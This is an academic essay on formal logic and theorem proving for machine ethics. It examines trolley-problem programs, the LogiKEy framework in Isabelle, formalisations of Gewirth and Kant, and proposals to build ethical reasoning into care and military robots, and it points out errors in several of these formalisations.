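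Berreby and colleagues therefore separate the facts from the ethics. Their program uses the event calculus to describe tracks, people and crashes without moral terms, then applies separate rules to determine which actions are impermissible. It also traces chains of causes. Pushing the man causes a crash that removes the trolley from the track before it reaches the five. A rule forbids this because it prevents one bad event by means of another. Throwing the switch prevents the crash into the five directly, and the death on the side track does not help prevent it. Given a choice between pushing and switching, the program classified only switching as permissible.

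This method handles the trapdoor better, since a crash into one of the two men still stops the trolley. Berreby and colleagues chose it partly because of such cases. In their example, Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock, and she is the cause even though Billy would have shattered it if she had not.

However, their rule for weighing good against bad can permit an action that kills more people than it saves, because it compares events in pairs. It forbids an action if some bad event involves more people than some good or prevented event. An action that saved two people in one crash but killed three others in separate crashes would pass, because each comparison sets one death against two people saved.

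| Program | When harm counts as a means | How much good is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Pereira and Saptawijaya | The programmer has labelled the killing intentional | Fewer deaths than from doing nothing |
| Berreby and colleagues | A bad event in the causal chain brings about the good or prevents another harm | No harmful event outweighs a good one |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | The good disappears once the program deletes the victim | A total above 0.5 |

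Pereira and Saptawijaya later replaced the labels with a calculation. *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* models reasoning about what would have happened if a different event had occurred, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causes.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object to both earlier approaches for a different reason. They argue that programs without operators for knowledge and intention can produce contradictions like the one about the knife. Berreby and colleagues avoid the problem by equating intending a harm with using it as a means. For the switch and push cases, this gives the same verdicts with a simpler formalism.

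The approaches lead to different verdicts when two agents do the same thing with different intentions. In an example from the 2017 paper, two self-driving cars must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but the second car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. The first car's action satisfies the doctrine and the second's does not. This is a sensible judgment of the second car's character but a poor guide to what it should do. If it may take only permissible actions, its bad intention rules out hitting the dog, and the only alternative is to hit the person. An engineer also needs access to the robot's intentions to apply the test.

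### The argument for requiring proof

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu go so far as to claim that machines are already artificial moral agents, as Nallur, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, note. The case for requiring proof does not depend on that claim. It has four premises:

1. People can write the code of ethics in a formal logic.
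2. The formulas the program starts from are true.
3. Proofs arrive in time.
4. A proof gives better assurance than testing does.

If all four hold, a robot that acts only on proof will do nothing impermissible, and people can know this in advance.

Bringsjord and colleagues support the first premise by pointing out that ethicists already work with explicit principles and arguments. Yet the logic in their demonstration could not express even Asimov's laws. Roughly, their sketch of the first law obliges every robot to prevent any state that would injure any human, so a hospital robot in Troy, New York, would have to prevent a fall in Vienna.

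An obvious repair is to add the principle that "ought" implies "can", but logicians first have to decide what "can" means. In *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, van Berkel and Lyon (2026) formalise ten readings of the principle in "sees to it that" logics, the family that includes Horty's. For instance, "can" might mean that it is still possible for nobody to fall, or that the robot has an action that guarantees nobody will. The robot's duties depend on which reading is chosen, and a manager who approved the law in English would probably not know that anyone had chosen one.

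Bringsjord and colleagues reply that if people cannot state a code, nobody should send robots into life-or-death situations that need one. That is sound advice, and it resembles Calinescu and colleagues' willingness to cancel a robot. But it requires only that experts can express the principles "in clear English", which is too weak a standard. The doctrine of double effect meets it, yet the formal version of the doctrine omits the fifth condition and has errors in two others.

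### True premises

A proof that an action is permissible is only as reliable as the facts it starts from. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* argues that even simple ethical rules require a robot to work out what other people believe and want, and which facts an action changes and which it leaves alone (the frame problem). DCEC partly addresses both problems. Its fluents persist until an event ends them, so nobody has to write a formula to specify that the switch does not change colour when the trolley moves, but this works only for events that somebody has listed. Its operators let a robot represent a nurse's beliefs, but the robot needs another way to find out what those beliefs are.

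The trolley program also assumes that P3 will die and that his body will stop the trolley. The 2017 version could not represent uncertainty, though the researchers were already working on a way to do so. A person on a real footbridge would have good reason to doubt that a body could stop a trolley, and that doubt alone might make the push impermissible.

Contradictory premises are worse than false ones, because a robot that requires proof could use them to prove that any action is permissible. Bringsjord and colleagues mention neglected duties as a likely source of contradictions. Their example is Chisholm's puzzle, with a surgeon who fails to operate. They were working on logics that avoid the contradiction, and dyadic obligation is one of the results.

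Defenders can fairly reply that a robot without explicit premises also acts on assumptions, but ones that nobody can read. A hospital ethicist could find the line in the trolley program that requires the agent to save P1 and P2, and ask why it is there. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have preferred to derive that duty from more basic premises.

### Proofs that arrive in time

Bringsjord and colleagues estimated that a robot's code, general knowledge and local facts would total at most about four million formulas, and thought that provers could already handle that many fast enough. The switch case had only 39 formulas and took more than two seconds. The figures aren't directly comparable, because DCEC is harder to reason in than the logics they had in mind, and provers and computers have improved since 2017. Still, two seconds would often be too long for a robot deciding what to do about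 a trolley.

First-order logic is *undecidable*, which means that no program can always tell, in a finite time, whether a conclusion follows. A suitable search will eventually find a proof if the conclusion follows, but it may run forever if the conclusion does not. DCEC includes first-order logic and so has the same limitation, which faster machines cannot remove.

*Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) gives a proof-search procedure for simpler logics of the kind used in the intensive-care example, with a check for loops that guarantees the search will stop. This is an advance on the 2005 work, which relied on people to help with the proofs. But the search may still take a long time, and these logics cannot express the intentions on which double effect depends.

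A robot can also have a time limit for finding a proof, after which it treats the action as not permissible. This is cautious if waiting is safe, but if the woman on the kitchen floor has lost consciousness, a robot that waits for a proof that it may call an ambulance does her more harm than one that calls without one. The 2006 fallback, in which the robot suspends its behaviour while people investigate, has the same weakness on a ward at night.

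The rule requires a robot to have a proof before it acts, but lets it do nothing without one. Engineers could correct this by requiring a proof for waiting too, but then the robot might run out of time with no permitted option. It would be better to work out proofs in advance for emergencies that designers can foresee, and have the robot construct proofs during operation only for decisions that can wait. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord similarly propose a library of common proof patterns.

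Time limits also affect F1 and F3b, which an action passes when the program *fails* to find a proof. If the search for a prohibition stops too early, a forbidden action appears to be allowed. An action should therefore fail these conditions if time runs out, although a careless programmer could easily let it pass.

### What a proof is worth

Bringsjord and colleagues defend the last premise by arguing that testing relies on induction. A robot may pass every test and still fail the next time, whereas the conclusion of a valid proof must be true if its premises are.

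The inference in such a proof is deductive, but its premises rest on induction, because people know how trolleys, drugs and patients behave only from observation. A proof is still valuable because it can divide the large claim that the robot behaves well into many small ones that people can test separately. For example, doctors can test whether a certain dose is safe for an adult.

Proof and testing also catch different mistakes. A prover that used F1 exactly as printed would produce valid proofs that forbidden actions are permissible. One test with a forbidden action would expose the error. The researchers' software presumably used the correct definitions, since the switch and push test cases came out as intended.

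People also have to trust the prover. The 2006 paper required natural deduction, a style of proof close to how mathematicians argue, because hardly anyone can read proofs by *resolution*, the method many automatic provers use. ShadowProver's published algorithm uses resolution for its first-order steps. An overseer might therefore be unable to follow its proofs, and nobody had yet proved that the program was sound.

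When a prover produces a proof, a small, separate program can check each step, so users don't have to trust the prover. F1 and F3b are satisfied when a search finds nothing, which leaves no proof to check. In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues addressed this problem by looking for a counter-model, a situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. A checker could examine that too. But DCEC defines its operators entirely through proofs and excludes reasoning with models, so when ShadowProver finds no prohibition, it returns only the word "fail".

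## Testing moral theories in a theorem prover

The trolley programs judge one action at a time. Before installing a moral theory in a hospital robot, someone should also check whether its principles contradict each other and what else they imply. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) distinguishes three tasks. Compliance checking compares an action with a set of norms, consistency checking establishes whether the norms can all hold together, and entailment checking establishes whether a certain obligation follows from them.

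A theorem prover can show that an obligation follows from a set of premises. Showing that it does not follow, or that the norms are consistent, requires a model finder, which searches for a situation that makes all the premises true. ShadowProver has no accompanying model finder.

### One logic defined inside another

LogiKEy, the framework that Benzmüller and his co-authors propose, has both tools. It is based on higher-order logic (HOL), in which "all" and "some" can refer to properties and functions as well as objects. This makes HOL expressive enough to define other logics. A deontic formula φ becomes a property that each possible world has or lacks. If R(w, v) means that world v is acceptable from the standpoint of world w, then obligation is

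(O φ)(w) := ∀v (R(w, v) → φ(v))

This is the possible-worlds account of obligation from standard deontic logic (SDL). Principle K follows from the definition, and principle D follows if the designer also assumes that some world is always acceptable.

The usual host program is Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof a person writes. Its Sledgehammer command passes a step to automatic provers, and its Nitpick command searches for models and countermodels. Because the deontic logic is a set of definitions, these tools work on it unmodified, and a designer can switch logics by replacing a short file, about 30 lines long for a dyadic logic called system E. The definitions could misrepresent the logic, so LogiKEy's developers also require a proof that the two agree. They have a pen-and-paper proof for system E.

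### The same rules in two logics

Benzmüller and colleagues demonstrate the exchange with European data protection law. Let p mean that a company processes Peter's data lawfully, and e that it erases them. Leaving out the condition that the law applies to Peter, the rules are:

1. The company ought to process the data lawfully. Both logics write this as O p.
2. If it has not done so, it ought to erase them. SDL has ¬p → O e, and system E has O(e | ¬p).
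3. If it has done so, it ought to keep them, as its contract with Peter requires. SDL has O(p → ¬e), and system E has O(¬e | p).

The company has in fact processed the data unlawfully (¬p).

| Question | SDL | System E |
|---|---|---|
| Can the rules and the fact all hold? | Nitpick finds no model | Yes, Nitpick finds a model |
| Does a contradiction follow? | Yes | The provers find none before time runs out |
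| Ought someone to kill Mary? | Yes | No, Nitpick finds a countermodel |

The rules have the form of Chisholm's puzzle, so they lead to a contradiction in standard deontic logic (SDL). Any statement follows from a contradiction, including one about Mary, who has nothing to do with the data. The contradiction does not arise in system E.

However, system E still does not determine what the company should do. In the best worlds overall, the company processes the data lawfully and keeps them, so system E implies O¬e, meaning that the data ought not to be erased. It implies only a conditional duty to erase them, given unlawful processing. Benzmüller and colleagues had tested in the SDL version whether the company should erase the data and whether it should keep them, and got a proof of both. They did not repeat those two tests in system E. A smart home that acted on its unconditional obligations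 would keep data that the law requires it to delete. Carmo and Jones's logic, which LogiKEy also includes, is designed to derive an actual duty once the breach is settled, so it could give a third result.

The choice of logic also matters when a language model writes the formulas. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) applies LogiKEy to 103 short arguments, 47 of them typical of bioethics. In one, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the conclusion is that you ought to give it. The language model translates the argument, and Isabelle tries to prove the conclusion. If the proof fails, the model revises its explanation, up to three times. The best combination, GPT-4o with SDL, succeeded in 77.67% of cases, and both language models tested did worse with first-order logic. Success means only that Isabelle verified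 some explanation, not that the patient ought to be treated, because the model can add whatever moral premise the proof lacks when it revises the explanation.

### Gewirth's argument for rights

The most ambitious theory formalised in LogiKEy is the philosopher Alan Gewirth's principle of generic consistency. According to Gewirth, anyone who acts for a purpose must accept, on pain of self-contradiction, that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, reconstructed the argument roughly as follows:

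1. I act for a purpose, so the purpose is good from my point of view.
2. I need freedom and well-being for any purpose whatever, so they are necessarily good for me.
3. What is necessarily good for me ought to come about, if it is possible.
4. What ought to come about ought to be possible.
5. My freedom and well-being are possible exactly when nobody interferes with them, so nobody ought to interfere. That gives me a claim right to them.
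6. Nothing so far depends on who I am, so every agent has the same right.

People wrote the outline, and automatic tools found the small proofs that connect the steps. Isabelle checks the whole argument in under a second on an ordinary laptop. The work uncovered premises missing from Gewirth's version, and steps 3, 4 and 5 now include them. Step 4, for instance, changes the familiar "ought implies can" to "ought implies ought to can".

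This is useful to Gewirth's critics as well as his followers. Someone who doubts that one person's need can give other people duties can now reject step 3 without disputing the other steps. Step 5 is also questionable because, with the words "exactly when", it counts anything that makes well-being impossible as interference by somebody. If an incurable disease destroys Ada's well-being, the axiom implies that some individual is interfering with her.

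Nitpick confirmed that the axioms are consistent by finding a model with two possible worlds and one individual. However, a model with only one individual is a poor test of a theory about what people owe each other.

The formal version also depends on choices that a reader of the informal argument might miss. One axiom makes being an agent an essential property, so the woman on the kitchen floor remains an agent, with her rights, when she loses consciousness. Many people would welcome that result, but philosophers could dispute the axiom behind it. Gewirth's agents act voluntarily, for purposes they choose freely, whereas the formal definition requires only that an agent "acts on purpose", a term the axioms leave largely open. If an engineer entered as a fact that a care robot acts on the purpose of fetching pasta, Isabelle would prove that the robot has a right to freedom and well-being.

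Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that they do not aim to defend Gewirth's theory, only to show that a computer can handle one so complex.

### Kant's universal law in Isabelle

Under Immanuel Kant's formula of universal law, people should act only on a maxim that they could will everyone to follow. A maxim is the principle someone takes themselves to be acting on. Interpreters disagree about what goes wrong when a maxim fails the test. On the practical reading, which Christine Korsgaard defends, the maxim would defeat its own purpose if everyone adopted it. For example, a false promise to repay a loan gets me money only because most people's promises are sincere.

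In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) added this reading to Carmo and Jones's logic as an axiom, in about 100 lines of Isabelle code. A maxim has three parts: circumstances C, an act A and a goal G. The axiom prohibits a well-formed maxim if it would be ineffective once everyone adopted it. Given the premise that nobody believes a statement everyone utters falsely, Isabelle proved that lying is prohibited, because a lie works only if someone believes it. It also proved that joking is permissible.

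Singh restricted the axiom to well-formed maxims after finding that it becomes inconsistent if it also covers maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal. The philosophical literature had not discussed this problem with the principle.

But the printed definition of "well-formed" excludes far more than such maxims. It requires, in every possible world,

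¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A)

The formula ¬(C → G) is true only where C is true and G is false. A maxim is therefore well-formed only if, in every world, the circumstances hold, the agent does not perform the act and the goal is not reached. So there is no world in which everyone acts on the maxim. This makes the statement "if everyone adopts it, it is ineffective" trivially true, and the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim, including those about joking. But Isabelle also proved that joking is permissible, so either the code differs from the printed definition or the premises of that proof contradict each other. Nitpick found a model for the axiom, but that check does not cover premises added later for a particular case.

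Singh's treatment of the murderer at the door raises the same suspicion. A murderer asks where his intended victim is, and Korsgaard argues that lying to him is permissible because he is deceiving you. Singh wrote premises to represent Korsgaard's argument, and Isabelle proved the conclusion. But the proof uses only an assumption about well-formedness and the fact that the murderer is at the door, so it does not follow Korsgaard's argument. Singh notes in a code comment that the common-sense premises are unused.

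Singh also wrote eight tests of faithfulness to Kant, one of which requires that obligations never contradict each other. Singh's version passed all eight, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the logic without any Kantian axiom passed none. This shows progress over Kroy, but Singh used these same tests while developing the system.

### A false promise in FULL

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) takes the same practical reading but builds a new logic for it, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL). A maxim in FULL joins an act to a purpose with an operator, written For(act, purpose). A surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save the patient's life therefore has a different maxim from a murderer who cuts him to take his job. Olson leaves out circumstances because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want. In an example from Singh, a man called John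 Doe includes his own name among the circumstances in which he will lie for money, so almost nobody else could follow his maxim.

In the main example, Karli wants money to travel and considers promising Jan to repay a loan, with no intention of doing so. Her maxim is

M = For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

A fixed procedure replaces the names with variables and produces the universal law: everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. The proof also needs three background facts. Somebody else wants travel money too (B1). A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it (B2). People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones (B3). The verdict follows in these steps:

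1. Karli wills the universal law. By B1, she thereby wills a world in which someone makes a false promise.
2. By B3, nobody in that world believes promises.
3. By B2, promising there does not bring in money. Karli therefore wills that her own promise will not get her the money.
4. Karli also wills her maxim. In FULL, acting for a purpose implies that the act causes the purpose, so she wills that her promise *will* get her the money.
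5. A rational agent cannot will both. The maxim is impermissible.

The proof reaches the conclusion Kant wanted, but it doesn't need the universal law. Karli's promise to Jan is false, and under B3 one false promise is enough to stop everyone believing promises, so steps 3 to 5 follow without step 1. Kant's point was that a lie that works for one person fails when everyone tells it, but under B3 it fails even when only one person tells it. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional abuse and plans to add quantifiers such as "most" and "few", which might restore Kant's point.

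In a second result, Olson shows that never helping anyone, for the sake of leisure, is impermissible, and concludes that Karli must help someone. But an obligation in FULL includes a purpose, which carries over from the forbidden maxim, so the theorem is strictly the odd claim that Karli must help someone *in order to have leisure*.

None of this is automated yet. Olson wrote the proofs by hand and assumed that someone supplies the maxims and background facts. A program could derive the universal law, and probably the proofs of impermissibility. Permissible maxims are harder, because a maxim is permissible only if no contradiction follows. FULL includes first-order logic, so a search for a contradiction may never end, and Olson has not yet defined models for FULL that could show that no contradiction follows. Olson counts the surgeon's maxim as permissible after seeing no contradiction in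 it.

### A robot that compares logics

Lokhorst (2011), in *Computational Meta-Ethics*, proposed that a robot should do some of this testing itself. The robot would have one fixed set of deontic principles, which Ernst Mally published in 1926, and seven logics with different meanings for "if … then". A monitoring module would combine Mally's principles with each logic in turn and check four formulas. For each formula, it would run a theorem prover and a countermodel finder at the same time and use the first answer it got.

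| Formula | Should it be provable? | Logics that prove it |
|---|---|---|
| A → O A: whatever is so ought to be so | No | Strict, Łukasiewicz, intuitionistic |
| O A → A: whatever ought to be so is so | No | Strict, Łukasiewicz, RM3 |
| O(A ∨ B) → (O A ∨ O B): a duty to do one of two things is a duty to do a particular one | No | Strict, Łukasiewicz, RM, RM3 |
| O A → ¬O¬A: duties never conflict | Yes | Strict, Łukasiewicz, intuitionistic, RM3, KR |

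Only KR passes all four tests. KR is a relevance logic, designed to require a connection between the "if" and "then" parts of a conditional. A related logic called R proves none of the four formulas.

The method works, but people choose the criteria the robot uses to compare logics, and the result depends on the fourth. Someone who believes in genuine moral dilemmas would want "duties never conflict" to be unprovable, and the robot would then choose R instead. R is also the only one of the seven logics that meets a further criterion Lokhorst mentions, that a logic should not derive duties from purely factual statements.

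The module would also be slow. The prover needed several hours for two of the formulas in Łukasiewicz's logic, and finding one countermodel in the intuitionistic case required human ingenuity. KR and R are both undecidable, so the module might never reach a result on them, which Lokhorst says would be fatal on a battlefield or in a hospital. It did reach one in this trial, but a robot that adopted KR would face the same risk with every later question.

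### What a verified theory is worth

A proof that a moral theory is consistent rules out very little. A code that required care robots to leave fallen people on the floor would be consistent. A proof that a theory implies some duty gives people a reason to accept the duty only if they already accept the theory's premises. If the duty is absurd, the proof can instead give them a reason to reject the premises.

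Defenders of formalisation mostly agree, but they claim it has a different benefit, which is exposing hidden premises. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) gives an example from Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God. Gödel's text doesn't specify whether "every individual" covers all possible individuals or only those that exist in a given world. Someone has to choose before Isabelle will accept the argument, and some results depend on the choice. An automatic prover also found an inconsistency in Gödel's version that nobody had noticed.

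Formalisation can also hide premises. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026), in *Many Logics, One Methodology*, warn that people who reuse a formal library may inherit its assumptions without knowing it. For instance, some mathematical libraries define 1/0 as 0 because this simplifies proofs. They recommend keeping such choices visible and open to revision. A hospital that bought a "verified Kantian" module would likewise inherit B3, perhaps without knowing it.

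On balance, the defenders have the stronger argument, at least for theories that people will read. The faults in B3 and in the definition of "well-formed" are easy to demonstrate because Olson and Singh wrote both down exactly. If they had merely written in an essay that lying undermines trust, readers would have had nothing so definite to correct. But Isabelle did not detect either fault, and it would have kept accepting proofs that relied on them.

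None of these systems has run on a robot. LogiKEy's design allows for an ethical governor, but in 2019 its developers left applications to cars, smart homes and social robots for future research. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld (2024) also had such governors in mind in *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy*, but they tested their work on court cases about who owns a captured wild animal. Lokhorst calls his robot, which has no body, a "proof of concept".

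Singh does not consider the Kantian system ready for deployment because it has no program for turning real situations into maxims. For the woman on the kitchen floor, one maxim might be "When an adult refuses an ambulance, I will not call one, in order to respect her decision", and another might be "When an injured person is afraid of being a nuisance, I will not call an ambulance, in order to save trouble". Both could describe the same robot in the same situation, and someone has to choose between them before the prover can start.

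## Joining a norm-following robot to a theorem prover

Singh's Kantian system can prove that lying is prohibited, but it has no camera with which to observe its surroundings. Jackson's robot can distinguish a washroom from a corridor, but its software cannot represent a nurse's beliefs or the robot's own intentions. In 2014 the US Office of Naval Research began funding a project to combine both sets of abilities in one robot.

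### What the project planned and what it showed

Scheutz led the project at Tufts University, with Malle at Brown University and Bringsjord at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. In Rensselaer's *Teaching Robots Right from Wrong*, Scheutz describes moral competence as roughly the ability to "learn, reason with, act upon, and talk about" the laws and conventions that people tend to agree on.

Malle told Kevin Stacey of Brown in an interview that his lab would study how people acquire norms and assign blame, computer scientists would build a prototype from the results, and his lab would then test whether people trusted it. One of his examples was a self-driving car whose drunk owner wants to take the wheel because his child is having a seizure. Malle also warned that building a single "moral module" would be a grave mistake, because moral competence involves perception, learning, decision-making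 and communication.

Tufts University's *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots* describes a plan to combine Scheutz's robot architecture, DIARC, with a hierarchy of formal systems for ethical reasoning. DIARC would provide the framework for perception, action and communication. Other programs would translate people's English into logic and the robot's proofs back into English. The project was to end with demanding demonstrations of robots acting ethically when goals and values conflict.

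Bringsjord's group describes smaller demonstrations. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019), a set of lecture slides, reproduces a paper on akrasia, or weakness of will. An akratic robot believes it ought to do one thing, does something incompatible because it wants to, and later believes it should have done its duty. The researchers wrote this definition in DCEC, the language they also used for double effect, and demonstrated it on two real robots tempted to break the principles of just war. Bringsjord's RAIR Lab describes another demonstration, in which a robot faces a dilemma over a medical kit. If the robot finds a creative solution that satisfies its obligations well enough, such as dividing the kit in half, it adopts that solution; otherwise, it makes a choice.

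The slides describe the reasoning system as "designed to integrate with" DIARC, but neither they nor the project's web page reports a trial in which a DIARC robot sent a proposed action to the prover and acted on the answer. The groups seem to have worked mostly in parallel. Only one of the dozens of papers on the web page, about virtuous machines, pairs the Rensselaer researchers with one of Scheutz's regular co-authors. Jackson's planner did connect DIARC to a logical solver in 2021, but for a single norm and without beliefs or intentions.

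### Fast checks first, proof last

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, describe the system that was meant to support DIARC. It has four layers:

1. A fast, shallow check flags situations that need ethical reasoning. Its design draws on the framework behind Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.
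2. The next layer reasons by analogy, looking for a past decision in a similar case.
3. If that gives no confident answer, a slower layer reasons in DCEC.
4. The last layer adds counterfactuals to DCEC, such as "If Jones had been more empathetic, Smith would have thrived." The ordinary "if … then" of logic cannot express these, because it makes any conditional with a false first part true.

DIARC receives the answer from the first layer that finds one. This saves time, since a robot choosing which cupboard to open does not need a proof. But the prover runs only on cases that the faster layers pass on. Suppose the woman on the kitchen floor says "I'm fine" in a slurred voice. If the first layer does not flag this, no ethical reasoning takes place. If the second layer confidently matches the case to an earlier fall in which she was fine, the robot leaves her there and the prover never starts.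 Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give no error rates for either layer, although the value of the design depends on them.

The design also comes close to the single moral module that Malle warned against, because the robot's ordinary software calls on it only in special cases.

### Ethics in the operating system

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord were not satisfied with this design either. They argue that every robot's operating system must contain an "ethical substrate", a layer between the sensors and motors and the higher-level software. Every plan and every change to the software would have to pass through this layer. The four-layer system fails this requirement because DIARC can act without calling it. Anyone could also remove the system and still have a working robot, just as drivers disable the speed limiters in their cars.

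They illustrate the need for a shared check with a hospital robot. One software module obliges the robot to take care of a patient's needs. Another reports that he needs money and that the robot has no legal way to get any. The robot's own knowledge includes the following:

- Taking care of someone who needs money means giving him money.
- To give money, the robot must have some.
- It can get money only by selling drugs or by some other, legal activity.
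- Selling drugs is illegal.

Checking each module separately revealed no problems. But when the researchers combined the modules with the robot's knowledge and its ban on illegal acts, the theorem prover SNARK found a contradiction.

The robot could then reject the newest module, or the program could repair the premises with as few changes as possible. The number of changes is a poor guide, because deleting either the ban on illegal acts or the premise that the patient needs money would remove the contradiction with one change. Somebody has to mark the premises that the program may not change.

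The operating-system proposal defends well against a careless supplier whose new module makes a nursing robot deal drugs. It is weaker against an army that captures a robot, since the army could replace the whole computer. A substrate that nobody can alter would also preserve its designers' mistakes. For example, the published test for whether an action is forbidden contained one negation too many, and a hospital that found such an error in its robots would want to correct it the same day.

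Building the substrate is the third step of Bringsjord's general method, which Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, summarise:

1. Choose one or more ethical theories and, within them, a particular code, such as the laws of war.
2. Write the code in a formal language and automate the reasoning with a prover.
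3. Build that reasoning into the robot's operating system.
4. Install the system in a physical robot.

For their own 2021 case study, they count step 1 as complete, steps 2 and 4 as partly complete and step 3 as incomplete. They add that step 3 would need no new research. This seems optimistic, because the 2015 chapter listed formal verification of the substrate as a remaining task and noted that very few people are trained to do it. The lab also had no access then to the operating systems of healthcare or military robots.

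### What the robot and the prover exchange

Whichever layer the prover sits in, the robot has to supply it with certain information and get certain things back.

| Direction | What passes | In the case of the woman on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Robot to prover | Facts | She is on the floor and does not respond |
| Robot to prover | Prohibitions | Do not call an ambulance if she has refused one |
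| Robot to prover | Intentions | The robot means to get her medical help |
| Prover to robot | Verdict | Call |
| Prover to robot | Reason | The facts and the norm behind the verdict |
| Both | Time limit | The verdict must arrive before the call is due |

Intentions are on the list because the doctrine of double effect depends on them. In their 2017 paper on the doctrine, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord set a minimum called the grey-box requirement. It must be possible at any moment to establish what the system intends and what it is forbidden to do. A black box, which only turns sensor data into actions, does not meet this requirement. An engineer could ask it to state its intentions in words, but would then have to trust the answer. A white box reveals everything the system believes and intends, which is more than the doctrine requires. A grey box could contain a neural network, provided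 that it exposes the system's intentions and prohibitions.

An engineer cannot always work out a system's intentions from the values it assigns to outcomes. Most people place a high value on winning a million dollars, but few intend to do it because they know it is out of reach.

A planner with explicit goals meets the requirement more easily. In a classic STRIPS-style planner, each action has preconditions and makes some facts true and others false. The planner receives a goal, such as "the woman has medical help", and looks for a sequence of actions that achieves it. The goal expresses the intention, so the designers only have to specify which actions are forbidden. A system that only maximises a reward has no such goal to inspect. For such systems, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest dividing the description of the world into separate variables and adding explicit goal states.

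The prover must also detect when harm serves as a means. For planners, they propose that one effect is a means to another if it is a precondition of some action in the plan and the other effect results from a later action. Suppose a robot locks a patient in her room because it can clean the corridor only when she is out of the way, and then makes tea. Locking her in is a precondition of the cleaning, and the tea comes later, so the definition wrongly counts her confinement as a means to the tea. It also fails to count her confinement as a means to the clean corridor, because the corridor becomes clean through the cleaning itself, not through a later action. They present the definition only as a sketch, but an engineer who copied it would reproduce both errors.

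### An illustration: the fall rule as a proof

The repaired fall rule of the ALMI care robot can show how the exchange might work. This is an illustration, and no robot has run it. It leaves out the deadlines and uses `refused` to mean that the woman is responsive and does not assent to a call. In DCEC, O(r, t, φ, χ) means that at time t, in situation φ, robot r ought to do χ. The rule becomes two conditional obligations:

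- Norm A: O(r, t, floor ∧ ¬refused, call)
- Norm B: O(r, t, floor ∧ refused, ¬call)

The robot believes both norms and the definition of `refused`. Suppose the woman has fainted. B stands for belief and I for intention.

1. B(r, t, floor), from the camera.
2. B(r, t, ¬responsive), from the program that listens for an answer.
3. B(r, t, ¬refused), from line 2 and the definition.
4. B(r, t, floor ∧ ¬refused), from lines 1 and 3.
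5. I(r, t, call), from line 4 and Norm A, by DCEC's rule that an agent intends what it correctly believes to be its duty.

The verdict is to call, based on the two reports and Norm A. Norm B does not apply because it requires a refusal. If the woman had clearly said no, the robot would have believed that she was responsive and did not assent, and under Norm B it would have intended not to call.

Suppose the microphone is broken. The camera shows a person on the floor, but the robot has no belief about whether she is responsive. The prover can derive neither `refused` nor `¬refused`, so neither norm applies, and a robot that acts only on proof leaves her there. The designers could prevent this by having the listening program report "no reliable answer" as a fact the prover can use as a premise, and by adding a norm that the robot calls in that case.

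The deadlines cause a subtler problem. ALMI's rule requires the robot to call within four minutes, but that duty does not by itself prove that the robot may call in the first minute. Similarly, a duty to visit a friend this week does not make it acceptable to visit at three in the morning. A robot that needs proof for each action would also need an explicit permission to call at once.

### Proving in advance, on demand or from memory

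The illustration depends on whether someone is on the floor, whether she is responsive and whether she assents. If each of these can be true, false or unknown, there are 27 combinations. Engineers could run the prover on all of them in advance and install the results in the robot as a table. The robot could then look up its answer immediately, and people could read every entry before the robot went into anyone's home.

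This soon becomes impractical, because 20 true-or-false facts already make more than a million combinations. The alternative is one general proof that the robot complies in every situation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that such a proof requires statements about all possible formulas, which the 2017 version of DCEC could not express. It could express the narrower claim that a robot complies at all times in one given situation.

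Proving on demand covers combinations of facts that nobody listed, but the answer may come too late or not at all. A third option is to store each proven verdict and reuse it when the same facts recur. In a joint paper with colleagues, Nallur makes the related suggestion that a robot short of time could consult a stored record of what the people affected prefer.

A stored verdict can go out of date. If the woman signs a statement on Tuesday that she never wants an ambulance, the robot should not act on a proof from Monday. If the robot stored the premises along with the verdict, it could quickly check whether they still hold. That check is enough for a verdict with a complete proof, but not for a verdict that an action is allowed because the prover found no prohibition. Tuesday's statement adds a prohibition without changing any of Monday's premises, so verdicts of this kind need a new search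 whenever someone adds a norm or a relevant fact.

### When the reports contradict each other

So far the prover has received one consistent set of facts. But a home's camera may show Ada on the floor while a bed sensor shows her in bed. Bringsjord and colleagues designed a program called the adjudicator for such conflicts and tried it on a military case.

A NATO squad suspects that terrorists in a former hospital are preparing an attack, but there may be civilians inside. The adjudicator must decide whether destroying the building satisfies the doctrine of double effect. Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the only condition in doubt is whether the good would sufficiently outweigh the harm.

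| Source | What it reports | Does the good outweigh the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| High-altitude drone | Nobody is inside | No |
| Low-altitude drone with a bug | Somebody is both inside and not inside | No view |
| Wall-penetrating radar | Two people seem to be assembling a weapon | Yes |
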